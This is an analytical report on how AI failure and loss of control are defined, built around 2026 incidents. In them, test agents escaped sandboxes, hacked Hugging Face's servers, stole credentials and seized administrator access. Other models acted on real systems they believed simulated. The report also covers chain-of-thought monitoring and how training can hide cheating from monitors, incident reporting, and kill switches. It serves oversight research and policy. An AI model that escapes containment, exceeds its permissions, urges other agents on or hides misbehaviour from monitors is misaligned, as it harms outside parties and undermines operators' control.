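Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also copied some private test data to a public page. A few days later, agents gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's research computers. OpenAI said none of this affected its customers' data or its products. It called the incident a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

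Anthropic disclosed four incidents involving its Claude models. In one, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target of its exercise, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

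Anthropic at first described these cases as closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently believed everything was simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models' behavior was also misaligned, because they had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic is now working on better isolation to address the operational failures and better training to address the misalignment, though it believes proper isolation alone would have prevented all four incidents.

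### The Hugging Face attack under each definition

| Definition | Does the attack qualify? | Response it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| California's damage threshold | No | Whatever the company's own safety plan requires |
| Failure rate | Between 0.7% and over 90%, depending on which agents count | Retraining and further tests |
| Unrecoverable state | Mostly no, though copied data cannot become secret again | Rebuilding systems and replacing passwords |
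| Loss of control in the EU Code of Practice | Yes, on a literal reading | Better controls before and after release |
| Loss of control in the International AI Safety Report 2026 | No, because OpenAI regained control within days of noticing | Ordinary incident response |
| Stix and colleagues' three degrees | A deviation, the mildest degree | Fewer tools and permissions |
| "Serious incident" in the EU AI Act | Disputed | A report to the EU without undue delay |
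| "Control incident" in US guidance | Yes, and OpenAI had already had one two weeks earlier | Shutdown, investigation and stronger containment before restarting |

Most of the definitions that exclude the attack require great or lasting harm, while those that include it depend on whether the agents went beyond limits that people had set. OpenAI could shut its agents down once it knew what they were doing, but it clearly had not been directing them reliably, which is enough to meet the EU Code's definition.

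Under Stix and colleagues' definition, this incident is a deviation because the damage was limited. They describe deviations as easy to contain, but this one wasn't especially easy, since OpenAI rebuilt a cluster of computers and stopped all work with the model mainly responsible. Cases like this need separate measures of severity and persistence.

The failure rate depends on which agents are counted. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for the test, so the 700 attackers were between 0.7% and 3.5% of the total. But of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. A safety test that ran each agent alone would have missed this, as would calculations that treat failures as independent, because whether an agent attacked depended heavily on what others were doing.

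Anthropic's figures vary even more. Its first search found three incidents in 141,006 test runs, or one in 47,000. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found four, or one in 120 million, but many of those transcripts came from work unrelated to hacking. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, the same model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The overall average therefore poorly predicts what the model will do when it gets stuck on an impossible task and has a way out.

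The attack was mostly recoverable because Hugging Face could replace stolen passwords and OpenAI could rebuild its computers, but nobody can make copied data secret again.

### A failure before any harm

On 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which advises companies that train and test advanced agents. It uses the US government's new term "super intelligence" for systems that most people still call AI. The document covers today's agents, so the term does not have Bostrom's meaning of a machine far more capable than people.

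In a "control incident", one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the rules, controls or security measures their operator has set to limit the task or keep humans in charge. An event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one.

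By this definition, OpenAI had a control incident no later than 26 June, when agents gave themselves administrator access to Artifactory, the internal service that supplied them with software packages. It arguably already had one in May, when agents used the same service to reach the internet. The definition would therefore have required OpenAI to respond at least two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's servers. Christiano had defended placing failure at the point where people lose control, before the worst harm. This definition applies the same idea on a much smaller scale.

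Deciding which actions are "significant" is difficult. The agencies leave a common severity scale to future work and ask each organisation to set its own criteria until then, so two companies could count very different numbers of incidents. NSA's (2026) press release about the guidance describes control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts" that are outside the user's intent. That wording could exclude the events of June, when the agents had not yet attacked anyone outside OpenAI.

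"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to act. If hidden text on a website tricks an agent into sending out private files, the agencies treat the action as instructed and do not regard it as the primary cause of a control incident. They take the same view of a model if someone deliberately built a secret trigger into it. Separating agents that cross a limit by themselves from agents that somebody has turned against their operators helps in finding the cause, but the owner of the stolen files needs much the same help in either case.

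*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) gives a clear example of a control incident. Anthropic had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website, though nobody had hacked the model or asked it to use the real site. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them.

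The exclusion is harder to apply when agents instruct one another. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on the company's system. Another then posted "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. The second agent was neither the operator nor an obvious adversary. The definition allows for several agents, so investigators can treat the group as the source of the incident. This would be harder if a criminal had planted one such message among the 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged.

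In the Anthropic incidents, by contrast, none of the prompts specified which systems were in scope or where the model could look for the hidden code. The definition can still apply, because it covers "implicit" limits as well as explicit ones, but a company could dispute which limits it had implied. Under the guidance, companies should state the limits of each task clearly, which should reduce such disputes.

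### Ten practices, six of them for afterwards

The agencies recommend ten voluntary practices, arranged in five stages.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and install technical controls. 2. Get staff and the organisation ready to respond. |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Check and secure the monitors. |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence. 6. Limit and shut down unwanted activity. |
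| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work. |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify the government. 10. Share information publicly. |

The first two practices apply before an incident. Monitoring has to start before one and continue throughout, and the other six practices apply after a company has noticed something. Prevention still gets a lot of attention. The first practice alone contains ten recommendations, including giving agents only the access they need, using each virtual machine once and allowing connections only to approved addresses. But the agencies do not rely on prevention alone, because they say companies should also expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit" weaknesses in their security.

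The agencies emphasize response because they define failure as an agent crossing a limit. At that point most of the possible harm may still lie ahead, and a quick shutdown can prevent it, whereas no response is possible after human extinction. The agencies do not show that response would work against a system much more capable than today's, and their definition does not depend on whether it would.

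The "Recover" stage concerns only whether a developer can safely restart its agents. Help for outsiders appears under "Report", as coordination with affected parties. Cleaning up after one group of agents can help prevent the next break-in, but the five stages make recovery look like something that happens once, after the danger has passed. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found a digital key that earlier agents had left in the company's storage and used it to regain administrator access.

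Some researchers had called for planning of this kind before the break-ins. RAND, an American research organisation, published a report on emergency preparedness for loss of control in 2025. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) examined how China's AI regulations could contribute to emergency planning and compared them with foreign laws and companies' voluntary standards.

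*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposed that a company write a "national security case" before releasing an advanced system, making claims about why the system was acceptable. It defined an incident as any event that weakened one of those claims. The company would have to report the incident to a government agency within 24 hours, and the agency could then coordinate emergency containment and investigate the cause.

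This definition covers both misuse and agents acting on their own, since a criminal's success could weaken the company's claims just as much. But the company would have to write its case only before public release, and the model that drove the Hugging Face attack was never intended for public release. The October guidance covers models in training and testing, but it is voluntary. Neither would have obliged OpenAI to act in June.

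NIST had also held a workshop in May on managing incidents, with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists work still to do, including updating the agency's general advice on cybersecurity incidents and clarifying the responsibilities of the companies that develop models, the companies that deploy them and the people who use them.

### Warnings before the attack

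OpenAI had several warnings before its agents reached Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual scanning of the research network. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and to agents using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop.

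On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked Artifactory out of service, staff discovered that the agents had taken it over. Staff took it offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and closed the holes they knew about. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of the response had not known about the message board or understood what it meant.

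OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI connected the attack to its agents only on 20 July, after another alert on 19 July.

These events support the argument that containing an agent does not give people control over it unless they can also detect an escape. A sandbox, an isolated environment for running software, works only until an agent finds a way out, and its owner cannot know in advance how long that will take. People cannot direct or stop an agent if they do not know it has left. OpenAI could have shut the agent down at any time during the three-day attack, but it did not know that it needed to.

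Detection was not enough either. On 27 June, staff knew about the scanning and could have stopped the test, but decided not to. Pausing it until they understood the message board would have caused a delay, but might well have prevented the July attack. The October guidance recommends setting criteria for incidents in advance, practising the response and automating some of it, so that less depends on the judgement of whoever is on call. It also tells companies to strengthen containment before restarting, but OpenAI had already done some of that on 5 and 6 July, when it fixed particular holes without understanding why the agents were looking for them.

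People also had little time to react during the attack. Early on the morning of 11 July, one agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal data. Hundreds of others joined in, and by the afternoon one of them could run its own commands on the servers. A team that took a day to investigate an alert would have missed most of this.

Automated monitors are faster, but a model can mislead them. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught its own incidents. The monitors that block dangerous actions in real time caught them reliably. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. The tests used incidents Anthropic already knew about, so they provide weaker evidence about unseen kinds of misbehaviour.

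A company may also find an incident long after it ends. Anthropic's fourth case happened in January, but the company discovered it in August, after its first search missed the relevant transcripts. By then, the main remaining task was to tell the affected organisations.

### What companies must report

The new American laws do little to make companies report break-ins like these. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that no federal law clearly requires such reports, and that no break-in so far has clearly met the reporting standards in state laws. Most of California's reporting categories require an injury or death, but the one for models that deceive their developers does not.

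The Hugging Face attack comes closest to that category, though whether it belongs there is debatable. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the agents whose records they examined had disguised some of their actions. In the cases they saw, however, the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer, not people. The disguised actions were also small tests, though more sophisticated ones would have been harder to find.

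OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules for the most capable models. According to Fischer and Presta, the Office judged the disclosure insufficient. They add that the Act may not have required a report, since the attack caused no death or injury, no disruption of critical infrastructure and arguably no serious harm to property. The Commission says in its guidance that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but the guidance is not binding.

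Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed the Office's inquiry in October. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, with some arguing that its research exemption applies. If they are right, the EU's rules would not cover the stage at which all of these break-ins happened. In December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that formal investigations of both companies could begin within the month, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

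When the law is unclear, companies decide when to disclose incidents. OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached an Australian government website with health statistics. It waited a month to tell the government, then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared its early findings sooner. Google took nearly two months to disclose publicly that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked. Hoefer describes another case, in which an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company noticed in late September and told the police in early October, so most of the delay would fall outside a rule that counts time only from discovery.

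There is a reasonable case against demanding everything at once. Hoefer points out that a candid report of what failed, what engineers knew and when helps others prevent the next incident but can also help someone suing or prosecuting the company. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that a critical report could discourage companies from inviting outside investigators. They say this concern affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

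A company that reports voluntarily can also decide which questions investigators may answer. Wijk and colleagues had unusually good access at OpenAI. They spent six days there and saw more than a thousand unredacted records, though many were missing a small part of the activity. But the agreed scope left out how well the safeguards had worked, how OpenAI had responded and how the behaviour arose during training. METR wants investigations to trace misbehaviour to its causes and check whether planned fixes would address them, according to the news site The Decoder. It accepts that this could take weeks or months. Anthropic has given METR wider access and an initial eight weeks to investigate the company's four incidents.

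### What a count of reports can show

The Loss of Control Observatory, which tracks reports of AI systems acting outside human control, counted more than 300 in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June. Agents may have been misbehaving more often, or more people may have been looking. News of OpenAI's role in the Hugging Face attack broke on 21 July and might have prompted people to report things they would previously have ignored.

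Suppose agents cause 10,000 incidents every month, and people report 1.6% of them in June and 3% in July. Reports rise from 160 to 300 although the agents have not changed. Even if incidents did double, and people also used agents twice as much, the failure rate would stay the same.

An incident count also depends on how an incident is defined. The Hugging Face attack could count as one incident or 700, one for each agent that took part. Unless severity is also recorded, a raw total gives the attack the same weight as an agent buying the wrong groceries. The count also leaves out agents that hide their actions well.

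Collected reports are more useful for finding patterns than for measuring how common incidents are. Hoefer argues that they can show which controls fail repeatedly, which safeguards catch the failures, and which alarming events seldom lead to harm. Near misses are especially valuable because they should be more common than disasters and reveal weaknesses before anyone gets hurt. For example, several companies might each find that an agent had used a software service to reach the internet. Each case might seem unimportant alone, but together they would give other companies a reason to check that service.

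To estimate a rate, someone has to search a known set of records, including those in which nothing went wrong. Anthropic did this with its 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. At present, usually only the companies can run such a search, because they hold the records.

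## 2025–2026: where the mitigations work against each other

The company in the earlier example had to choose between measures A, B and C only because it could not afford all three. Some mitigations conflict regardless of budget, because one damages something the other depends on. In four such conflicts, the two sides are trying to prevent different failures.

### Training away the evidence

Many current models write out their reasoning step by step, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A second model can monitor this text and raise an alarm if, say, a coding agent writes that it will cheat on its tests. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measured how well such monitors could predict a model's behaviour, using 13 evaluations in 24 test environments. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the reasoning did substantially better than one that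 saw only actions and answers.

A developer who defines failure as a rate will be tempted to use the monitor in training and penalize the model whenever the monitor finds a bad intention in its reasoning. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2025 with a model doing programming tasks. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning.

Suppose a model cheats on 10% of its tasks and a monitor catches 80% of the cheating, so it flags 8% of tasks and misses 2%. After training against the monitor, the model cheats on only 6% of tasks, but the monitor catches a tenth of the cheating, flagging 0.6% of tasks and missing 5.4%. The true failure rate has fallen by 40% and the measured rate by more than 90%, while undetected cheating has nearly tripled. That might be acceptable if each case of cheating does little harm, but not to somebody worried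 about loss of control, who needs to know when a model is working against its operators.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a statement by about 40 researchers from competing companies and outside institutes, asks developers to protect models' readable reasoning as a source of evidence. It gives two reasons why the reasoning may be readable. On hard tasks, the usual design of language model has to use written text as working memory. On easier tasks, the model doesn't need to write its reasoning down but tends to anyway. Training against the reasoning probably weakens this tendency more than it weakens the need to write on hard tasks. Monitors might therefore still catch a long, complicated plot after they had stopped catching simple misbehaviour, though a model could also learn to write in ways that people misread.

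The statement recommends that developers measure monitorability, publish the results and consider returning to an earlier version of a model if the score drops during training. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, adds that companies should generally avoid training a model's reasoning to "look nice". It does not recommend that companies publish the raw reasoning, because outside pressure might then push them to clean it up. Neither document treats readable reasoning as an absolute requirement. Korbak and colleagues accept that a developer could reasonably give up a little monitorability for a dramatic improvement in alignment.

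Companies have found it hard to keep the reasoning out of training even when they meant to. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026), a technical error exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the scoring system in about 8% of training episodes. OpenAI made a similar mistake with GPT-5.4 Thinking, in 1.5% of the episodes in the affected training runs. OpenAI found no clear damage, since seeing the reasoning had no measurable effect on the scores and the model's monitorability stayed about the same.

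In Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (2026), an outside reviewer mostly agreed but described a kind of damage these tests would miss. If a model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the episodes where the scorer could read its reasoning, and lost points only there, it would be penalized for this in 15 of every million episodes overall. Over a very large training run, that could be enough to teach the model not to mention the subject, but an average monitorability score would barely change. The reviewer estimated perhaps a 3% chance that the training had suppressed something of this sort.

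One compromise is to accept a "monitorability tax" of extra computing and slightly lower ability in exchange for reasoning that is easier to monitor. OpenAI's 2025 study found that a smaller model thinking for longer could come close to the performance of a larger model thinking briefly, and was easier to monitor. The study also found no meaningful decline in monitorability over two large training runs, but the model card for the later GPT-6 Astra reported a "substantial decrease", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* (2026). OpenAI uses significant computing to monitor all outside use of Astra that involves tools, but regards this as an extra layer of protection and alignment as the main one. The decline does not show that anyone trained against Astra's reasoning. It could have other causes, such as model size, since larger models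 can do more of their thinking without writing it down.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tried to repair the damage. They began with a small programming model that had learned to cheat without admitting it, so that a monitor caught only 1.4% of its cheating. They then rewarded it for reasoning that helps a reader predict the output. The reward for each output is

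The measure takes the log of the output's probability after its own reasoning, subtracts the log of the output's average probability after all the reasoning sampled for that prompt, and divides the difference by the length of the output.

Suppose the model reasons about a problem four times, and one of its answers has a probability of 0.8 after the reasoning that produced it, but 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 after the other three. The average is 0.3, so the first term, the reward, is log(0.8 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.98. If the answer were equally likely after all four, the reasoning would contain no information about it and the reward would be zero. A second term penalises the model for changing how it responds to a given piece of reasoning, which discourages it from inventing a private code.

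The same monitor then caught 37.4% of the cheating, while false alarms on honest solutions rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Without the penalty, it caught 54.5% but flagged 20.1% of honest solutions. Rewarding longer reasoning achieved almost nothing. Anwar and colleagues never showed the model the monitor's verdicts, so the model had no particular monitor to learn to evade. Still, the monitor missed most of the cheating, and they acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to conceal things selectively.

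A workable compromise is to train on results and use the monitor only to watch. However, Korbak and colleagues point out that if developers use a monitor to find and fix loopholes over many training runs, they may gradually select for models whose cheating the monitor misses.

### Learning from small failures

Developers often defend gradual release by arguing that real use exposes problems that tests miss. OpenAI describes its principle of "iterative deployment" as studying how systems behave in real settings and refining the safeguards as the systems become more capable. On this view, failures happen repeatedly, and the aim is to make them less frequent.

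In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly that organisations give a system consequential decisions only after it has performed reliably in less important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its owners would switch it off and redesign it. Nobody would give a machine that took instructions so literally access to the world's resources.

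People who define failure as an unrecoverable state argue that a limited first release works only if the early failures are repairable. In a hypothetical case, a flaw appears on average once in every 10,000 months of individual use, and a company releases its model to 30,000 people for a month before expanding to 10 million. The flaw has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in the trial. If it deletes a file each time, the trial is useful because the company can fix the flaw after about three people lose a file, rather than 1,000 a month. If the flaw instead causes an irreversible disaster, the trial has about a 95% chance of causing one.

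Limiting the number of users reduces the number of failures, but not how bad each one can be. To limit that, a company has to expand what the system may do in stages, for instance by letting it only draft payments at first and send them later. Staging permissions this way is the natural compromise, and it fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account of how organisations adopt technology. It also has to start before release, because the 2026 break-ins all happened during tests, when a schedule for admitting customers would have made no difference.

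The argument that people get only one try challenges this compromise. If a system behaves well because the stakes are low, its behavior is misleading evidence of how it will act when they are high. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that models already show some deception, but they consider it an engineering problem. They say developers can examine a model's internals, use other AI systems to catch deception, and rely on the ordinary controls around important decisions, such as financial checks. These are real advantages that are missing from the stories in which a superintelligence simply waits, but they vary with the system. A drop in monitorability like Astra's removes some of the evidence that a decision to raise the stakes would depend on.

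The case for gradual release also depends on companies learning from small failures, and the accidental training described above is discouraging. Anthropic had noticed one error that exposed Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning to the scoring system. A second, larger error affected the same model, went unnoticed for a long time and carried over to Mythos Preview. Redwood Research guesses that checking 100 random samples would probably have revealed it. Redwood adds that Anthropic did not rely heavily on readable reasoning in its risk assessments, so the company may take more care elsewhere. But it warns that the period in which such mistakes are "mostly embarrassing rather than catastrophic" is ending.

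More time between stages would give developers longer to find and fix a fault before they give the next system more power. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September 2026 that the industry must slow down, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed the same day. A slower schedule does not satisfy somebody who believes that the decisive fault will stay hidden until the last stage, and a compromise on the schedule alone does not seem able to resolve that disagreement.

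### Restriction and resilience

If failure means a superintelligence escaping control, it makes sense to limit powerful AI to a few organizations that governments can monitor. Narayanan and Kapoor call this nonproliferation, which includes export controls, licences for building powerful models, and bans on releasing a model's weights for anyone to download. They are more concerned about people using AI for terrorism, war, repression or profit, and about whether society can absorb the resulting harm. They argue that restricting AI can make those failures worse.

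They give three reasons. When many products depend on the same model, one weakness exposes all of them, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many machines running Microsoft Windows. Only the few permitted companies would have the deep access that safety research needs. Restriction also encourages people to neglect other defences, so a leaked model or a cheaper training method could do great damage at once.

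*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to organise those other defences. It traces harm through five steps: someone develops an AI capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, an initial harm follows, and that harm has wider effects. Restriction works on the first two steps, while adaptation works on the other three, where society can avoid the dangerous use, defend against the initial harm or remedy the wider effects. One example is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving away access to secret documents.

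| Response | What it reduces | Measures against the emails |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Dangerous use | Make staff names and addresses harder to find |
| Defend | Initial harm from that use | Train staff to spot such emails, and let few of them open the most sensitive files |
| Remedy | Wider effects of the initial harm | Keep some false documents on the servers, so that a thief can't trust what was stolen |

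In this report's terms, "avoid" and "defend" are mostly prevention, and "remedy" is mostly recovery. Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation to complement restriction, which they expect to become less practical as training costs fall. Training GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million in computing. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

The strongest reply is that a company can withdraw an online service but cannot recall copies of a dangerous model once strangers have downloaded its weights. Bernardi and colleagues themselves note that small teams with access to the weights can cheaply remove a model's safeguards, and that Meta's Llama model appeared online a week after researchers could request it. A government can later lift its restrictions on a model that proves harmless, so anyone who defines failure as an unrecoverable state has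 a good argument for waiting.

Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They argue that openly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most, so a restriction cannot gain much more time than that. They also fear that governments would need ever more power to enforce it, eventually deciding what research people may publish. They cite as a warning the American government's attempts to restrict encryption software, which courts and officials later rolled back. That rollback also counts against their warning, because it shows that a restriction can be reversed.

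Delaying attacks by a few months can help if defenders use the time. Suppose hospitals need six months to secure their software against attacks that a new model makes possible, and restricting access to the model delays those attacks by four months. Hospitals that start work immediately will be exposed for two months. Hospitals that treat the restriction as the solution, and start only when the attacks do, will be exposed for six months, the same as with no restriction. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that limiting access might help in the short run, and that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare.

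This suggests a compromise on timing, although in 2025 they had warned that a compromise between the two views was unlikely to work. They also rejected weighing each outcome's value by its probability, because estimates of AI risk are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. They recommended starting with policies that help under either view and so need no compromise, such as incident reporting, early warning systems, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government.

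The conflict arises only in their remaining group of policies, which includes promoting competition through open models. They admit that this could make a superintelligence harder to control, and advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. That advice is sensible for most policies but much weaker for open weights, because changing course affects only future releases.

### The cost of switching off

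In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack, two members of the US House proposed an AI Kill Switch Act. According to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down those systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, could order a system slowed or shut down if it can cause catastrophic harm.

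*AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the bill provides for intervention in a "loss-of-control scenario", which the bill defines as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend. Under that definition, officials could act before a disaster, which suits people who see loss of control as the failure to avoid. But an order to switch off a widely used model would itself cause harm, and a hospital that schedules its operations with the model would see the outage as the failure.

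OpenAI faced little of this problem in July because the agents it stopped were taking a test and no customers depended on them. When customers do depend on a model, a shutdown is harder to justify, even if the switch works perfectly. Suppose officials think a model may be about to cause $10 billion of damage, which a day's shutdown would prevent. If few businesses use the model and the shutdown costs $50 million, it is worth ordering whenever the chance of the damage is above 0.5%. If the economy relies on the model and the shutdown costs $2 billion, the chance has to be above 20%. Officials would wait for much stronger evidence, and the damage might begin before they had it.

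The definition of failure matters even more here than the degree of dependence. Someone who fears an irreversible catastrophe might put the possible loss at $100 trillion. A 1 in 50,000 chance of that loss would justify a $2 billion shutdown. At that threshold, almost any odd behaviour would be reason enough to shut the system down, and after a few false alarms everyone would probably ignore the rule.

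Under the 2026 international report's definition, even an obedient system can count as a loss of control if people depend on it, because the definition includes cases where control would be extremely costly to regain. The off switch may still work technically while no official dares to use it. This kind of dependence is central to Christiano's second story of failure.

A compromise is possible, mainly by making shutdown cheaper. The proposed Act already allows for throttling and suspension, so officials could slow a model down, or perhaps cut off its riskiest uses, while hospitals kept the functions they needed. Users can also keep another system or a manual procedure as a fallback. If it could cover 90% of the lost service in the example, the cost would fall from $2 billion to $200 million, and the chance needed to justify a shutdown would fall from 20% to 2%. Bernardi and colleagues recommend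 redundancy in critical infrastructure and rapid repair plans against cyberattacks, and both would help just as much after a deliberate shutdown. Companies would have to rehearse manual procedures so that people remember how to carry them out.

Having several suppliers helps for the same reason, so even people who mainly fear loss of control have some reason to accept Narayanan and Kapoor's argument against relying on a few companies. The benefit disappears if the replacement shares the fault or cannot handle everyone's work at once. It also depends on not having too many models that people run on their own machines, because a developer cannot shut down copies it does not host.

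None of this is law. In September Senator John Kennedy planned a separate bill that would require developers to build in a shutdown mechanism, but Stanciuc reported that neither party expected Congress to act soon on AI. Senator Mark Warner explained, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." Waiting makes fallbacks harder to build, because people forget how to work without the system.

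## Does the definition drive the mitigation, or the reverse?

Researchers who define failure as an irreversible disaster usually recommend prevention, while those who define it by error rates usually recommend more training. The definition may lead them to the mitigation, but the influence could also run the other way, since a researcher who is good at training image classifiers has a reason to define failure as something better training could fix.

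### Three fields and their ideas of failure

In 2021 Dean and colleagues compared how three fields handle failure: AI safety; fair machine learning, which studies discrimination in automated decisions; and human-in-the-loop autonomy, which deals with robots and other automated systems that work around people. They found that AI safety concentrated on robustness. Its researchers wanted agents that would reliably learn the right aims, so failure meant that an agent had the wrong aims, and the only recourse was to switch it off.

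Researchers in fair machine learning expected some failures, because no formula fully captures fairness. They wanted the people affected to be able to challenge a decision, and sometimes rejected a technology altogether. Engineers in human-in-the-loop autonomy wanted both robustness, meaning that each part of a system rarely fails, and resilience, meaning that there is enough redundancy that several parts almost never fail at once.

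This looks like evidence that definitions steer research, but Dean and colleagues mostly argue the reverse, that each field's values and inherited methods shape its idea of failure. AI safety borrowed from mechanism design, a branch of game theory in which the designer sets the incentives and lets the behaviour follow. People trained that way see a failure as a badly chosen incentive. Control engineers begin with how a machine moves, so they see it as instability.

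The comparison is based on a reading of each field's culture, not on counts of papers. It fits Bostrom and the corrigibility researchers better than the people who were already teaching robots to undo their actions. It is also dated, since the US guidance of October 2026 puts much of its emphasis on response and recovery.

### Consistent errors and scattered ones

A paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme shows how a new definition can lead to a new research priority. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether capable AI systems will fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving inconsistently. They gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

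error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average result lies from the right one. Variance is how much its results differ from one another. Their main measure, error-incoherence, is

variance ÷ error,

which runs from 0, when the model always makes the same mistake, to 1, when its errors are pure scatter.

Suppose a coding agent repeats a task many times, and a single test scores each attempt 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. If the agent passes 90% of the time, its error is 0.1, made up of a squared bias of (1 − 0.9)², or 0.01, and a variance of 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. Its error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, or 0.9. An agent that passes only 10% of the time has the same variance but an error of 0.9, so its error-incoherence is 0.1. With one pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence always equals the pass rate.

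Hägele and colleagues used a squared error like this one for programming tasks, where several tests check each attempt. For multiple-choice questions, they used a related formula based on the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench) and multiple-choice questions about AI risk. They did the work in summer 2025, and all these models are now well behind the best models.

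In the clearest result, errors became more scattered as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. They split the attempts at the median length, and the longer half was more scattered but about as accurate.

Making models larger had mixed effects. On easy general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors. On the hardest questions, their errors became somewhat less consistent, but that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, small models learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that the models learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

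### From scatter to industrial accidents

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI steadily pursuing a goal nobody gave it. In a blog post about the work, they imagine an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down.

Someone who accepted this might recommend the safety engineer's usual remedies for unreliable parts, such as redundancy, interlocks and backups. Hägele and colleagues tested one form of redundancy by averaging up to 32 answers from o4-mini. The variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers, but the bias did not change. They point out that an agent acting in the world often cannot undo an action and try again. Averaging therefore works best where mistakes are reversible.

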